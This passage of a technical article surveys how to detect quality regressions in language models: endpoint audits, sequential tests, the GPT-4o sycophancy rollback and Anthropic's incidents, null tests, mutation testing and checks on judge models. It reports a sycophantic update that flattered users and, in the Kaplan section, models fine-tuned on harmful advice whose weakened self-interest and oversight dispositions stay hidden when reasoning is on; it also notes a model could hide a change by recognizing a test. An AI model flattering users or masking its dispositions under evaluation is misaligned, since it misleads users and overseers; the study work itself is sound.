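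They then tested 31 endpoints (the addresses where companies offer a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded that company, but the researchers did not share the work with it before publication.

Outputs can change without getting worse. On programming problems, the discrepancy between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on resellers that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It warns that a pass applies only to the prompts sampled and does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model.

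Frequent testing is also expensive. At GPT-4.1's prices, running Gao and colleagues' test every hour would cost $146 a year for one endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this to 14 cents by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Their method sends only the letter "x" and requests one token. It averages each token's log probability over several requests, compares the averages from two periods, and uses the same shuffling procedure to judge the difference.

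The evaluation used 290 altered copies of five small models. Each method's score was the probability that an altered copy looks more different from the original than a second sample from the original does, so 0.5 is chance. The new method scored 0.92, compared with 0.88 for comparing answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for the test by Gao and colleagues. It detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints accessible in the study return.

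*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which the two most probable first tokens are almost tied, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. To find such prompts, a tester sends many short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

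The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked an earlier group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

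These methods cannot show what changed or whether the answers got worse, so they are best used to decide when to run a larger test. The customer-service company could check its rented model every hour and rerun its 1,000 cases only after an alarm, comparing the new verdicts with the stored ones.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

False alarms add up over repeated checks just as they do over many slices. If a team tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is

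1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Hourly testing at the 5% level would produce about 36 false alarms in 30 days. With the Bonferroni correction, the team would run each of 30 daily tests at the 0.17% level instead. But the team must decide the number of tests in advance, and a monitor may run for as long as the product exists.

In their study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, for a combined 42.8 years. A 5% threshold would have given nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum, which left 37 suspected changes. The rule has no stated error rate, and nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

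### Tests that stay valid at every look

A sequential test lets a team check results as often as it likes without raising the false alarm rate above a chosen limit. One way to build such a test is to place a series of bets against the claim that performance has not worsened.

Suppose the customer-service company starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time a case changes, it multiplies the stake by 1.3 for a negative flip and by 0.7 for a gain. If the two versions are equally good, flips and gains are equally likely, and the average multiplier is

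(1.3 + 0.7) / 2 = 1.

The bets therefore make no profit on average. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20, however long the betting continues, so an alarm that goes off at 20 has a total false alarm rate of at most 5%.

This flexibility requires more data. After the company's 40 negative flips and 22 gains, the stake would be 1.3⁴⁰ × 0.7²², or about 14, below the 20 needed for an alarm. The exact test on the same cases gave a one-sided p-value of 1.5%, but that test is valid only if the company checks the results once. If flips and gains continued in the same proportion, the stake would reach 20 after about 70 changed cases in total.

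The stake also shrinks when the model has not become worse. After 100 changed cases, half flips and half gains, the stake would be about 0.009. If the model then got worse, the alarm would need about 180 more changed cases instead of 70. The company could avoid this delay by starting a new test each month, but each new test would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to compare a model with an earlier version. Each new prompt goes to both versions, and a program scores the two answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network sets the bets, learning from earlier results which differences in score are likely to appear. If the tester allows a tolerance, ε, the test divides each multiplier by e^ε, so bets on a difference within the tolerance earn no profit on average.

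The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved each model at ten stages of the process. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered stages almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It flagged unchanged models less than 5% of the time. Because the test needs answers from both versions, a company that rents its model should store many answers from the old version before the provider withdraws it.

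People may also have to label the answers, which costs money. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) reduces the number of labels by starting from cheap predictions of what the labels will be. For each prompt that a person labels, the method calculates

estimate = average prediction over all prompts + (label − prediction) / relative chance of choosing that prompt.

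The second term corrects errors in the predictions. Dividing by the chance of selection lets the team label some kinds of prompt more often than others without biasing the result. The method then bets on whether these estimates exceed a tolerance, and again stops when the stake reaches its limit. When the predictions are good, the corrections are small, so the estimates are less noisy and the team needs fewer labels.

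### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

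Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's stored evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The A/B test and the training both relied partly on whether users liked the answers. People often like being agreed with, so a model that had learned to flatter could be expected to do well in the test. Testing more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this bias. The expert testers used a different kind of evidence, so their doubts deserved more weight than the number of testers suggested.

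OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and to offer some updates to volunteers first. These measures address the cause more directly than enlarging the same A/B test would.

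### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

The routing error, server misconfiguration and compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 overlapped. According to InfoQ, the misconfiguration affected servers using Google's TPU chips and corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, had a bug that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

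An unofficial summary of *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the timeline. The routing error began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The other two faults followed on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more traffic to the wrong ones, and the affected share peaked at 16% two days later.

A test suite would have had difficulty finding the routing error at first. If 1,000 test cases had gone through the same routing as customers' requests, only about eight would have reached the wrong servers, and even if all eight had failed, the score would have fallen by less than one percentage point. At the error's peak, about 160 would have reached them, enough to detect a serious loss of quality. But a suite that runs on separate test servers would miss a routing error no matter how many requests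 it affected.

Users noticed the problems first, but according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), their early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It started repairs in early September and finished rolling them out by September 18.

The faults were also hard to trace because they produced different symptoms on different types of hardware. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, so a test on one type is weak evidence of how Claude performs on the others. A provider that uses several types of hardware needs to run a small test suite regularly on every combination of model and hardware, through the same route that customers use.

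### Three changes to Claude Code

The three changes that made Anthropic's coding agent worse in March and April 2026 got past its tests for different reasons.

The first was the lower default reasoning effort, which Anthropic introduced on March 4 because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks. The company considered this a good trade but misjudged how much the lower intelligence mattered to users. They disagreed with the change, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

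The second was the faulty caching change of March 26. Anthropic meant the change to save money by clearing the model's old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, but human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's staff didn't catch it.

Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One was running only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. They later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

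The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression on the chosen evaluations, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on April 16. While investigating complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

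The evidence for that 3% is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic does not give the number of test cases, a confidence interval or the number of other evaluations that showed no drop. Finding the drop on two models makes a chance result among many evaluations less likely, though both models were tested on the same kinds of task. Removing the line was still sensible because it had little downside.

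Anthropic has said it will run a broad suite of tests for each model on every change to the system prompt and measure the effect of individual lines. It also said more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it promised longer trial periods and gradual releases. Fortune (2026) reported that the company rejected claims that it had not been open with users about these problems.

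### Why these faults were hard to recognize

OpenAI's update reached all its intended users within about a day and had one obvious symptom. Anthropic's two incidents lasted much longer, and each had several causes and affected only some users at a time.

| | GPT-4o update | Infrastructure bugs | Claude Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several training changes combined in one update | Three separate faults | Three separate changes |
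| Who was affected | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | A varying share of requests to several models | Different users at different times |
| From first fault to last repair | About 5 days | 44 days | 47 days |

When causes overlap, no single explanation fits all the complaints. A user with a long coding session in early April could have been affected by both the lower reasoning effort and the caching bug, while another user might have been affected by only one. Anthropic said the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

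A fault that affects only a small share of requests is also hard to detect among ordinary complaints. Suppose a company handles 100,000 requests a day and receives 100 complaints. Chance alone would make that number vary by about ten from day to day. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes those users ten times as likely to complain, it adds only about seven complaints a day. If it affects 16%, it adds about 144, far more than the normal variation.

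Actual complaints vary more than this because people react to news, new products and each other. They may also change their opinion of a model that has stayed the same. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common explanation for the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. Complaints are therefore weak evidence collectively, but one with a reproducible example can be very useful. Anthropic credits such reports with helping it find the Claude Code faults.

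Testing an internal version can also miss faults that customers encounter. Anthropic's staff used a build with experimental features, and its engineers did not initially see what customers saw. A fault in one group would be easier to find by sorting complaints and test results by public version, model, hardware and session length than by watching a single average.

All three accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. The incidents became public because users noticed them. Regressions too small or scattered to attract attention would not be included, so these three cases cannot show how often tests miss a fault.

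### Rollout, soak periods and rollback as tests

A gradual rollout begins as a canary release and then increases the new version's share of users in stages. It also works as an experiment if the company assigns users to the old and new versions at random. Holidays, news and anything else that changes what people ask then affect both groups equally, so a difference between the groups is likely to come from the version.

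Comparing two versions on live traffic takes more data than rerunning a fixed suite because the versions handle different requests. Suppose 20% of customers normally contact the company again about the same problem, and a new version raises this to 21%. The new version must handle about 13,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If the company receives 100,000 requests a day, this takes nearly two weeks with 1% of traffic going to the new version, but less than two days with 10%.

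If a new version is slightly worse, about the same number of customers will use it before the statistics reveal the loss, whatever share of requests it receives. A smaller share does limit the harm from a fault that takes staff a fixed time to notice. If a model that handles 100,000 requests a day starts paying refunds to the wrong people, and staff need a day to notice, the fault will affect 1,000 requests at a 1% share and 10,000 at a 10% share.

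A soak period keeps the new version at one stage for a fixed time before more customers receive it, because some faults take time to appear. The Claude Code caching bug started only after a session had been idle for an hour, so no number of short, continuous test sessions could have triggered it. The soak period should be longer than the slowest process that the update could affect, such as a customer's return visit or the monthly billing cycle.

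Neither method helps if the team measures the wrong thing. GPT-4o's update passed a trial with real users because the trial measured their approval, which did not show whether the model was flattering them. During a rollout, a company needs to count satisfied customers, but also read a sample of conversations and check for specific harms. Since it will look at the results repeatedly, it should use a sequential test or decide in advance when to look.

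Rolling back an update restores the old version and tests whether the update caused the problem. If complaints then fall, the update is a likely cause, although they might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad week. Restoring the old version for a random half of customers gives stronger evidence, but this is acceptable only if the fault is mild enough to leave the other half exposed for a little longer.

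A rollback that does not help is harder to interpret when several faults overlap. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, the caching bug was still active. Anyone judging the change by complaints over the next three days could have concluded that reasoning effort had not mattered. Engineers can separate the causes by undoing one change at a time and rerunning the same test cases, as Anthropic did with lines of its system prompt.

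Rollback must also be quick enough to limit the harm. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o and used a new system prompt as a temporary fix. A company that uses a provider's model should start gradually rolling out the replacement well before the provider withdraws the old snapshot, while it can still switch back.

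## Checking a test framework against known results

Several model versions passed OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, but users later found them to be worse. When a test shows no regression, the new version may be fine, or the test may be unable to detect the fault. A team can find out how far to trust its framework by running it on comparisons with known results.

Researchers can check a test framework the way laboratories check a scale. The scale should read zero when empty and 100 grams under a 100-gram weight, and its maker should state the smallest difference it can measure. The empty scale corresponds to a null test, in which the true difference is zero. The 100-gram weight corresponds to a positive control, a version of the model deliberately made worse. The smallest measurable difference corresponds to the minimum detectable change.

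The customer-service company could start by comparing the version in use with itself, entering the second copy as a new release. The framework should find about as many gains as negative flips. If the "new" version repeatedly did worse, the fault would have to be in the framework, such as a shorter time limit on the second run.

### Two null tests for cheaper models

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) applied these checks to changes that make a language model cheaper or faster to run. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and Kaplan repeated most of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The 220 prompts covered five subjects. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, saw one prompt and one answer at a time and rated the answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (complete and correct).

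The unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and each altered version answered it once. The score on a prompt is

score = rating of the altered version − average rating of the two reference answers.

The second reference answer reduces the noise. With only one reference answer, an unusually weak one would have made every altered version look better on that prompt.

The first null test compares the two reference runs. Both come from the same model with the same settings, so the expected difference is zero even if the judge is biased. The measured difference was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

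The second null test uses speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a smaller or compressed model propose tokens that the full model accepts or replaces. Suppose the full model would answer "yes" and "no" equally often, but the smaller one proposes "yes" 60% of the time. The standard rule accepts five-sixths of the "yes" proposals and replaces the rest with "no", so the final answers are split evenly. Apart from rounding, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's, but it has passed through much more software. If the first null test gives zero and the second does not, the fault is probably in the additional software.

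During development, the second null test exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality. Kaplan does not say what they were. In the final runs, the results were +0.05 for Qwen and −0.14 for Llama, and Llama's interval (−0.27 to −0.01) just excluded zero. At least one of four null tests would produce such a result by chance about 19% of the time. But Llama's deficit was concentrated in the hardest problems, where its answers averaged 1,185 tokens against 874 for the reference, so the software may have had another fault. Kaplan could not identify the cause.

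### What the compressed models lost

Before the run, Kaplan set an equivalence bound of 0.3 points. For a small change, the 220 prompts gave a 95% interval of about ±0.11 points, or a minimum detectable change of about 0.16 points. The intervals for single subjects were usually wider. For the 4-bit Qwen, they ranged from about ±0.1 points in arithmetic to about ±0.4 points on the hard problems.

The table shows the average change in rating after compression.

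| Subject | Prompts | Qwen, 4-bit | Qwen, 3-bit | Llama, 4-bit | Llama, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English explanations | 40 | +0.09 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −1.49 |
| Short Python functions | 60 | −0.06 | −0.84 | −0.17 | −3.11 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 40 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Chinese explanations | 40 | −0.16 | −0.91 | −0.12 | −2.02 |
| Hard mathematics and programming | 40 | +0.24 | −1.11 | −0.01 | −1.86 |
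| All | 220 | +0.01 | −0.70 | −0.10 | −1.84 |

Both 4-bit models were equivalent to their originals overall. For Qwen, the results also show equivalence in English, Python and arithmetic, but not in Chinese or on the hard problems, where the intervals extended beyond 0.3 points. The results therefore don't fully support Kaplan's conclusion that models compressed to 4 bits were indistinguishable from the originals in every subject.

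The 3-bit method damaged both models, but Qwen lost most on the hard problems and Llama lost most on Python functions. A company therefore could not have used one model's results to predict where the other would fail. Kaplan tested only one 3-bit method, and others might do less harm.

The small losses in arithmetic partly reflect the limits of the scale. The unmodified Qwen received the maximum score of 7 on every arithmetic prompt, so the scale could not show differences between good answers. Kaplan therefore also used a program to check answers where a correct answer existed. The unmodified Qwen solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems in its first run and 15 in its second, while the 3-bit version solved 12. That is a loss of five problems from the average of the two unmodified runs, compared with seven from the first run alone.

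### Positive controls of the wrong size

For positive controls, Kaplan used two versions of Qwen that skipped the later stages of the model's calculation, a speed-up called early exit. Kaplan recorded the losses measured in earlier tests, 0.59 and 1.05 points, as predictions. The framework measured losses of 1.07 and 1.67 points. These matched the predictions in direction and order but were 1.8 and 1.6 times as large, which Kaplan calls about a factor of two.

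Kaplan attributes the gap to two differences from the earlier tests, which used temperature zero and left out the hard problems. The hard problems account for most of the gap. Without them, the losses would have averaged 0.74 and 1.30 points.

A positive control can confirm that a framework detects a known loss, but it checks the framework's estimate of the loss's size only if the original measurement and the framework's use the same prompts and settings. The known loss should also be close in size to the losses that matter, because a framework that catches a one-point drop could still miss a drop of 0.2 points.

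### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan's second study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same approach to behavioral tendencies, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs. To create positive controls at graded doses, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase, at some of the same doses.

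Three sets of questions measured the effect. One tested self-interest, one tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator, and one contained clearly harmful requests that it should refuse. The first two sets had 30 questions each, and each question had six wordings. Kaplan treated the questions as the independent units because the wordings were related. A separate language model classified each reply as aligned (the desired behavior) or not.

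For the null test, 40 configurations of model, training and settings answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in three of 120 comparisons (two of 40 on self-interest, one of 40 on oversight and none of 40 on harmful requests). About six such false alarms would be expected by chance. If the true false alarm rate had been 10%, seeing only three would have been very unlikely.

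The minimum detectable change on self-interest was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, where nearly all replies were aligned and so varied little, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On the 35 harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points. To detect a five-point change on self-interest in the noisier configurations, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

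The table shows the change in Qwen's share of aligned replies on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, its share of aligned replies was 30 points lower. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions with reasoning off, compared with 2% with reasoning on.

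A better judge would not have revealed the change, because with reasoning on, the replies did show the desired behavior. A second judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7, also found almost no difference in that setting. Poor resolution was not the problem either, since the tests' minimum detectable change was smallest with reasoning on, where the damage went undetected.

### Settings as part of the measurement

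The result with reasoning on was correct for that setting but did not apply to the same weights with reasoning off. Since a version includes its settings, the model with reasoning off is a separate version and needs its own test. This matters because companies shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. Anthropic made a change of this kind when it lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code.

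Results can also differ at intermediate settings. At the 75% dose, Qwen lost 5 points when Kaplan limited its reasoning to 256 tokens, compared with 21 points with no reasoning in the same experiment. It is unclear why so little reasoning helps. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots also seemed to hide some of the loss, though the evidence is weaker.

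Another setting is how the harness treats unfinished answers. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that used up their token limit and asked again. In a later experiment, the harness cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% dose then showed a detectable loss of about 4 points, so discarding long replies had probably hidden part of the damage.

A null test also has to include the same sources of variation as the real comparison. Kaplan's two runs of each configuration agreed closely, but the unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. Some of the comparisons with reasoning turned on used different instances, so a 3-point difference there could come from the servers. If a company tests old and new versions on different machines, its null test should also use different machines.

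The conclusion also depends on the baseline. Kaplan compared each model with one fine-tuned on correct advice, which isolates the effect of the harmful answers. But with reasoning off, fine-tuning on correct advice itself lowered Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests by 31 percentage points compared with the unmodified model. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should compare it with the version customers have now, since they would experience the total effect of fine-tuning.

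An average over several tendencies can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Qwen's overall score across seven tendencies did not clearly change after fully harmful training, although its self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

Both of Kaplan's studies used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested deliberately induced changes, not a provider's ordinary updates. Most training doses had only one training run, and a single author chose or approved the test questions. The 30-point gap is too large to be noise, but it could be very different in a larger commercial model, so other teams need to measure both settings on their own models.

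### Seeding faults in neural networks

Software engineers use a related technique called mutation testing. They make many copies of a program with a small fault in each, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and run the test suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these faulty copies, or mutants, that the tests detect. A low score shows that the suite has gaps.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, adapted this to neural networks. They seeded faults in the training data, for example by deleting examples or falsifying labels, and in the training program, for example by removing a layer. They also altered trained models directly, which avoids the cost of retraining. Because a large test set will almost always contain at least one input that a mutant gets wrong, they scored each class of input separately:

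mutation score = (number of classes with a detected fault, summed over mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes).

If a suite for a ten-class model detects faults in six classes of one mutant and two of another, its score is 8/20, or 40%.

This approach can mistake the randomness of training for a fault, since retraining an unchanged model also changes some answers. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) therefore trained the original and each mutant 20 times. They counted a fault as detected only if accuracy differed significantly and by at least half a standard deviation. They drew their 35 types of fault from studies of real mistakes and built 24 of them into a tool.

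The tool searches for the mildest version of each fault that a test set can detect. Suppose the training data can reveal the deletion of 5% or more of the training examples, but the test set can detect the deletion only when it reaches 25%. If deletions can go up to 99%, the test set's score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5), or 79%.

To see whether the *DeepCrime* score reflects the quality of a test set, Humbatova and colleagues deliberately weakened one. From 10,000 images of handwritten digits, they kept only the 4,813 that the model classified with complete confidence. The *DeepCrime* score fell from 1.00 to 0.12, while the score from DeepMutation++, a tool that alters trained models, fell only from 0.059 to 0.051. Part of this difference comes from the scoring methods, because DeepMutation++ averages over single images while *DeepCrime* tests whether the whole set detects a fault.

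Humbatova and colleagues needed 13,400 retrainings to study five small systems with this method, and that many would be impossible with a large language model. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that repeating the experiment could still change the verdicts. It also describes a dispute over whether changing the training data counts as mutation, since some researchers consider the data closer to a test suite than to a program.

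For agents, *AgentAssay* proposes altering one part of the system at a time, such as the prompt, the tools, the model or the context, which requires no retraining. The customer-service company could delete the refund limit from the prompt and check that its suite fails. But some edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, do no harm, and a suite that still passes after one of them has not missed anything. The team therefore needs to confirm that each seeded fault makes the product worse before counting it.

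### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

A test suite could detect every artificial fault and still miss the mistakes that engineers make. *DeepMutation*'s faults were never meant to imitate human errors. Several studies of ordinary software have found that tests that detect artificial faults also tend to detect real bugs. According to *TensorMutation* (2026), researchers assumed the same was true for neural networks without testing it.

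Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, tested it on 86 real faults with known repairs. They started from each repaired version, seeded artificial faults with *DeepCrime* and DeepMutation++, and trained every model five times. For each test input, they recorded how often the repaired model was right and the faulty one wrong. They then compared the seeded fault with the real one in two ways:

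coupling = (sum of the smaller rate on each input) / (sum of the seeded fault's rates)

overlap = (sum of the smaller rate on each input) / (sum of the larger rate on each input).

Suppose three inputs reveal a seeded fault in 80%, 40% and 0% of runs, and the real fault in 100%, 0% and 60%. Taking the smaller of the two rates for each input and adding them up gives 0.8. Dividing that by the sum of the seeded fault's rates, 1.2, gives a coupling of 0.67. Dividing it by the sum of the larger rates, 2.0, gives an overlap of 0.40.

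For most types of fault seeded before training, median coupling was above 0.5, but median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Faults added to trained models generally scored lower on both measures. High coupling with low overlap suggests that the real faults affected many more inputs than the seeded ones. One likely reason, given in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), is that *DeepCrime* changes one element at a time, while a real fault may combine several.

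These results support using seeded faults to find gaps in a test suite, but not to estimate what share of real regressions it would catch. A suite with a mutation score of 90% won't necessarily catch 90% of real faults. The evidence also comes from small classifiers, so it may not apply to prompts and tools.

Model versions that a company has withdrawn can provide more realistic controls. If the company has kept them, it can run the current test suite on them and see which ones it would now block. These versions cover only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so the team still needs seeded faults for kinds of failure it has not yet experienced.

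### Checking a judge model

A language model that grades answers also needs to be checked. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares this to gauge testing in manufacturing, which separates real differences between parts from variation in the gauge and between repeat readings.

The easiest check is to have the judge score the same answers again. In the study of cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same rating the second time for 86% of Qwen's answers and 84% of Llama's, and nearly all the other repeat ratings were within one point. The judge's randomness caused only 8% to 12% of the variance in the scores, so adding prompts would have reduced the noise more than using a more consistent judge.

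But a judge can repeat the same mistake every time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models with about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave highly repeatable judgments but had a strong position bias, meaning they favored an answer because of where it appeared in a pair. Qwen chose the same position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Testers can avoid this by showing each pair in both orders or, as Kaplan did, by rating answers one at a time.

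Switching judges may change the verdicts more than rerunning the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeat runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time.

The next check is whether the results agree with human ratings, which requires that the human raters first agree with each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) used nine people to check two judge models on 300 answers. The people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, so they were unlikely to be the cause of any large disagreement with a judge model.

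Simple percentages of agreement can be misleading. If 80% of the customer-service model's answers are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The judge that approves everything scores (0.80 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or zero.

Norman and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The correction for chance explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally common verdicts and no ties. Ties may explain the rest, because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to include them.

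A judge validated on one kind of task may be unreliable on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people had stated a preference, but 20th on JudgeBench, where answers were objectively right or wrong. A company should therefore have people grade a sample of its own model's answers.

The last check uses answers known to be bad. Kaplan's classifier of medical advice labeled all 200 correct answers safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful, so the study's rates of harmful advice are probably too low. In the study of cheaper models, answers to the hard problems that a program marked correct received an average score of 6.07. Those it marked wrong averaged 2.45, and none received a 6 or 7.

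Human checks were more limited in the second Kaplan study. The behavior classifier agreed with reviewers on 96% of the sampled replies that took a clear position, but the sample had only 60 replies. Kaplan labeled 20 of them, and the other reviewer was an AI assistant.

### When a judge's biases cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it tests, because the same biases affect the scores before and after a change. This holds for a constant bias, such as rating every answer half a point too low, as long as the same judge scores both versions. Claude Opus 5 rated the Qwen answers 0.36 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 5 did. A team that changed judges between versions could therefore see a loss larger than Kaplan's 0.3-point bound even if the answers were no worse.

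Missed errors do not cancel completely, even when they are equally common in both versions. For the judge in the earlier example, which accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones,

measured change = (0.95 − 0.20) × true change,

so a real loss of 2 percentage points looks like a loss of 1.5. A change that the judge cannot recognize at all would not show up in any comparison, as Kaplan acknowledges. Nor would a change that a model hides because it recognizes the test.

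The more serious problem is a bias that favors one version. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists several biases found in earlier research, including preferences for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that later work linked the preference for the judge's own writing to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to who wrote it. If the customer-service company switches to a model from the same family as its judge, the new answers may therefore score higher than they deserve. Length may matter less than it used to, since Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one set of instructions.

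Even a moderate bias of this kind can hide a regression. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 80% to 75%, but the new version's bad answers are more fluent, so the judge accepts 35% of them instead of 20%. The judge accepts

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 20% = 80%

of the old version's answers and

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80%

of the new version's. The five-point loss disappears.

A null test cannot reveal this bias because it compares a version with itself, so the style of the answers stays the same. People need to grade a random sample of answers from both versions so that the team can compare how often the judge accepts bad answers from each. To detect a difference between acceptance rates of 20% and 35% with 80% power, the team would need about 135 bad answers from each version. At the two versions' failure rates, people would have to grade roughly 1,200 answers in all.

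## Whether a test set measures the right thing

If a framework passes its null tests and catches the faults a team seeds, it can detect changes in the score. It can still mislead the team about its product, because these checks don't show whether the stored answers are right or whether a higher score means a better product.

### Wrong labels and faulty checks

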